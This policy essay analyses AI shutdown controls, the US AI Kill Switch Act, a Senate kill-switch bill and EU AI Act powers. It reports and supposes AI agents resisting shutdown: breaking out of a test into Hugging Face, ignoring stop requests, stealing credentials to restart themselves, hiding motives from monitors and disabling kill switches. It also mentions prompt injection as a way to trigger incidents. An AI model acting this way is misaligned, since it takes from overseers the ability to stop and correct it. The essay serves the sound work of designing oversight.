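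The more a false alarm would cost, the surer people should be before they act. Suppose a real failure would cost $10 million. If the alarm is false, revoking one agent's credentials costs $10,000, while shutting down the data centre costs $10 million. By the earlier threshold for stopping a system, the operator should revoke the credentials if the chance of a real failure is above about 0.1%, but shut down the data centre only if it is above 50%. This assumes that either measure would stop the failure.

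It usually makes sense to start with the narrowest stop that might work and use a broader one if that fails. TechTarget notes that even a quick stop aimed at a company's agents can disrupt their legitimate work, so essential services need a backup.

Starting with a narrow stop is riskier against a system that adapts, because it may warn the system to move or to use credentials it has kept in reserve. The companies that disrupted the Glassworm botnet avoided this by closing all its channels at the same time. Operators can similarly prepare a narrow stop at each level, such as revoking an agent's credentials, blocking its addresses and freezing its machines, and then use them all together. This would disrupt far fewer people than shutting down a data centre, but it works only if the operator already knows which credentials, addresses and machines the agent is using.

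## Who may order an AI system to be shut down?

A law can require a company to be able to stop its AI system, to stop it when something goes wrong, or to obey a government order to stop it. OpenAI could have stopped its tests weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a law that only required the ability to stop them would have made no difference. A duty to stop them when something went wrong might have helped, and so might a government order, if the government had known enough to give one.

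The most detailed American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to have a stop control and to obey orders, but it would not require them to use the control on their own initiative.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. By 19 October it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans. In late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, before the new Congress takes over in January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because he joins the leadership of a Democratic House in January.

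The bill would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. Because the test uses current prices, a system could drop below the threshold as computing gets cheaper, without becoming any less dangerous.

The bill would cover a company only if it also offers the system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate system, the law would not cover a model released in January 2027 until January 2028, when a newer one may have replaced it. Counting a company's whole family of models as one system would avoid this gap. The Department of Homeland Security could settle which reading applies, because the bill would require it, acting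 through the cybersecurity agency CISA, to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

Companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also lists the ability to throttle a system. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, however, the department only has to consider requiring throttling, other graduated measures, and the ability to move essential work to a backup.

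### When the government could give an order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
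- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the category for deaths and economic damage has a minimum size. Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000 stop requests a day and ignore 1.4% of them, the average in the ShutdownMod tests on real developers' sessions. If ignoring a user's request counts as interfering with a lawful instruction, the company would have to report 14 covered incidents a day. Most would be trivial, but each would let the Secretary issue an order, limited only by the requirement that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

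The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model weights and its records of what the system did, and tell customers how the order might affect them. Preserving the weights lets investigators study the model afterwards and lets the company restore the service if the order was a mistake.

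The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. Appeals courts can usually suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill doesn't remove that power.

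Breaking the law's ordinary requirements would bring a fine of up to $2 million a day, and breaching an emergency order up to $20 million. The higher fine would be ruinous for a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year takes in more each day than the maximum fine. It would have other reasons to obey, since the Attorney General could take it to court and its customers might leave. Still, a fine based on revenue would work better for the largest companies, which are likely to run the most capable systems.

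### Would it have covered the OpenAI incident?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, so OpenAI's test arguably stopped being red-teaming when the agents got out. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

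Excluding tests makes sense because developers deliberately tempt their models to misbehave in them, and they would have less reason to do so if every bad result led to a federal report. A better rule would exclude only what stays inside the test environment. It would also cover models a company uses internally, whether or not it sells them.

Even if the bill had applied, the government would probably have heard too late. The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI received its decisive alert on 19 July, so its report would have been due on 3 August, five days after staff shut down the last version of the model. If the 15 days had started on 5 July, when staff discovered that somebody had taken control of the package server, the report would have been due the day after they began stopping the tests. An emergency power needs a much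 shorter reporting deadline, probably of hours.

### Other laws and proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

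Kennedy's difficulty went beyond one opponent. He told Fox News, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything that I can say" (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but neither proposal had a timetable for a vote.

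Congress is also arguing about how much to leave to the states. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring companies to report failed shutdowns could fall under that ban. An outline that one of the bill's sponsors published in November would instead keep state laws that protect people better than federal law does. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

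The European Union's AI Act already gives officials a version of the power that Lieu is seeking. The Next Web reports that since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $7.3 billion, 3% is $219 million, which equals about 11 days of fines at the American bill's maximum rate. The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used the power, because the AI Office, which enforces these rules, doesn't publish that information.

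The Commission's power covers models on the market, so it is poorly suited to a model that a company keeps to itself, like the one behind the July break-in. It is unsettled whether even the Act's duty to report serious incidents applied to that case.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, decide on loans or run critical infrastructure. Their makers must give the people overseeing them a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. This is closer to a category 1 stop on a machine than to cutting the power. An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and national authorities can order it off the market. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December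 2027.

In the United Kingdom, the government rejected an amendment on data-centre shutdowns, so it has no legal force.

| Law or proposal | Have a stop control | Use it when things go wrong | Obey a government order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Yes | No | Yes | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Yes | Company decides | No | Blocked in the Senate |
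| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No explicit duty | No explicit duty | Yes | Commission's powers apply since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commission proposed delay to December 2027 or later |

### The case for a government power

Congressman Ted Lieu argued in his office's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The best reason to give it that authority is that a company doesn't bear all the harm its system does.

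Suppose a needless shutdown costs a company $10 million, and a missed failure costs the company $20 million and other people $180 million. By the earlier rule for deciding when to stop, a company that counts only its own losses should shut the system down when the chance of a real failure is above 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%. If it counted everyone's losses, the threshold would be 10 / (10 + 200), or about 5%. So if the chance is 20%, the company would keep running a system that the public would want shut down.

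Liability for damages could narrow this gap, because a company that expects to pay for other people's losses has a reason to take them into account. But lawsuits take years, and a company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

### Objections and replies

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names who decides, but its list of incidents is so broad that the objection about when a shutdown would be justified is fair.

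Officials may also misjudge the danger or use the power for political reasons. They know less about the system than its developer does, and they are biased toward shutting it down. If the public would blame them for a disaster but hardly notice the cost of a needless shutdown, they might count a $10 million cost as $1 million. They would then order a shutdown whenever the chance of a disaster was above 0.5%, instead of the 5% that makes sense for society as a whole.

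Supporters can reply that the government already forces models offline without these procedures. In June 2026 its order on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to cut off every customer. The Kill Switch Act would at least require a specific incident, a report to Congress and the chance of a court review. That is a good argument for the bill's procedures, but they would apply only to orders under the new law, and officials could still use older powers that have fewer safeguards. The bill also sets no end date for its orders. A shutdown order that expired after a week unless a court extended it would be harder to abuse, and a week is long enough to deal with most emergencies.

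A second worry is that a shutdown could harm people who rely on the system. The Express Tribune reports that in the debate on Kennedy's bill, Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's thresholds would exempt most developers of medical software, but a hospital's software may run on a large company's model and would stop if that model were shut down. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules. Requiring backups for essential services before anyone orders a shutdown would be safer, since nobody can arrange a backup in the middle of an emergency.

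Attackers might also try to exploit the power to order a shutdown. The House bill doesn't give the government a way to switch off a model directly, so an intruder at the Department of Homeland Security couldn't do so either, but could send a company a forged order. This is a good reason for the department to sign its orders digitally. More subtly, an attacker could cause a covered incident on purpose, for example by using prompt injection to make an agent pursue a goal that its developer didn't intend. Officials might respond by shutting down a service that millions of people use. They would need to consider whether a narrower measure, such as suspending the hijacked accounts, would be enough.

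The bill's limited reach is the hardest objection to answer. It would cover companies that offer a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Putting model weights online for anyone to download may not count, and a developer ordered to shut down its model couldn't recall those copies. The bill would let the department investigate abroad where other laws allow it, but a foreign company with no American business has little reason to obey. A law that reaches the largest companies selling in the United States is still worth having because their systems can affect the most people, though it will be worth less if downloadable models become as capable as theirs.

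### Ordering a shutdown after the system has resisted one

Suppose a developer tries to shut down a widely used model after it behaves strangely, but some of the model's agents have stolen administrator credentials and restart themselves. This would be a covered incident under the House bill, because the agents interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction. The Secretary therefore orders the developer to shut the model down.

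The order is addressed to the company and has no effect on the agents. It could still help if the company has another control that the agents can't reach, such as the power supply to its servers, but hesitates to use it because doing so would cut off all its customers. Large fines for disobeying the order could persuade the company to act, and it could tell its customers that it had no choice.

A shutdown order is useless if the agents have disabled every control the company has, and a daily fine doesn't give the company a way to comply. The company might not even have to pay, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days. This exception shouldn't apply to an emergency stop, though it is sensible for a late form or a software bug.

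The cloud provider, the owner of the data centre or the electricity company might still be able to stop the agents, but the Secretary could give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". A cloud provider that earned enough from selling access to the model might count as a covered entity, but a company that only owned the building wouldn't. The Attorney General could go to court, but these agents would keep working while the lawyers prepared the case.

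Even the notice to customers could alert an AI agent to the order before the company has carried it out, since some agents read their users' email. The bill requires the notice "to the extent practicable", which should allow a company to stop the system first and notify customers afterwards. CISA's rules should make that explicit.

When Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Semafor reported that AI models had already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the kill switch. The bill would require companies to have a shutdown capability, but that doesn't guarantee it would work against such a model. Companies wouldn't have to test it or keep it out of the system's reach. CISA would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but following them would be voluntary.

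Two changes would make the law much more useful in this case. Companies should have to prove regularly that their stop controls work while a model is trying to defeat them, and the Secretary should be able to give orders to whoever hosts the system if the developer's own controls fail.
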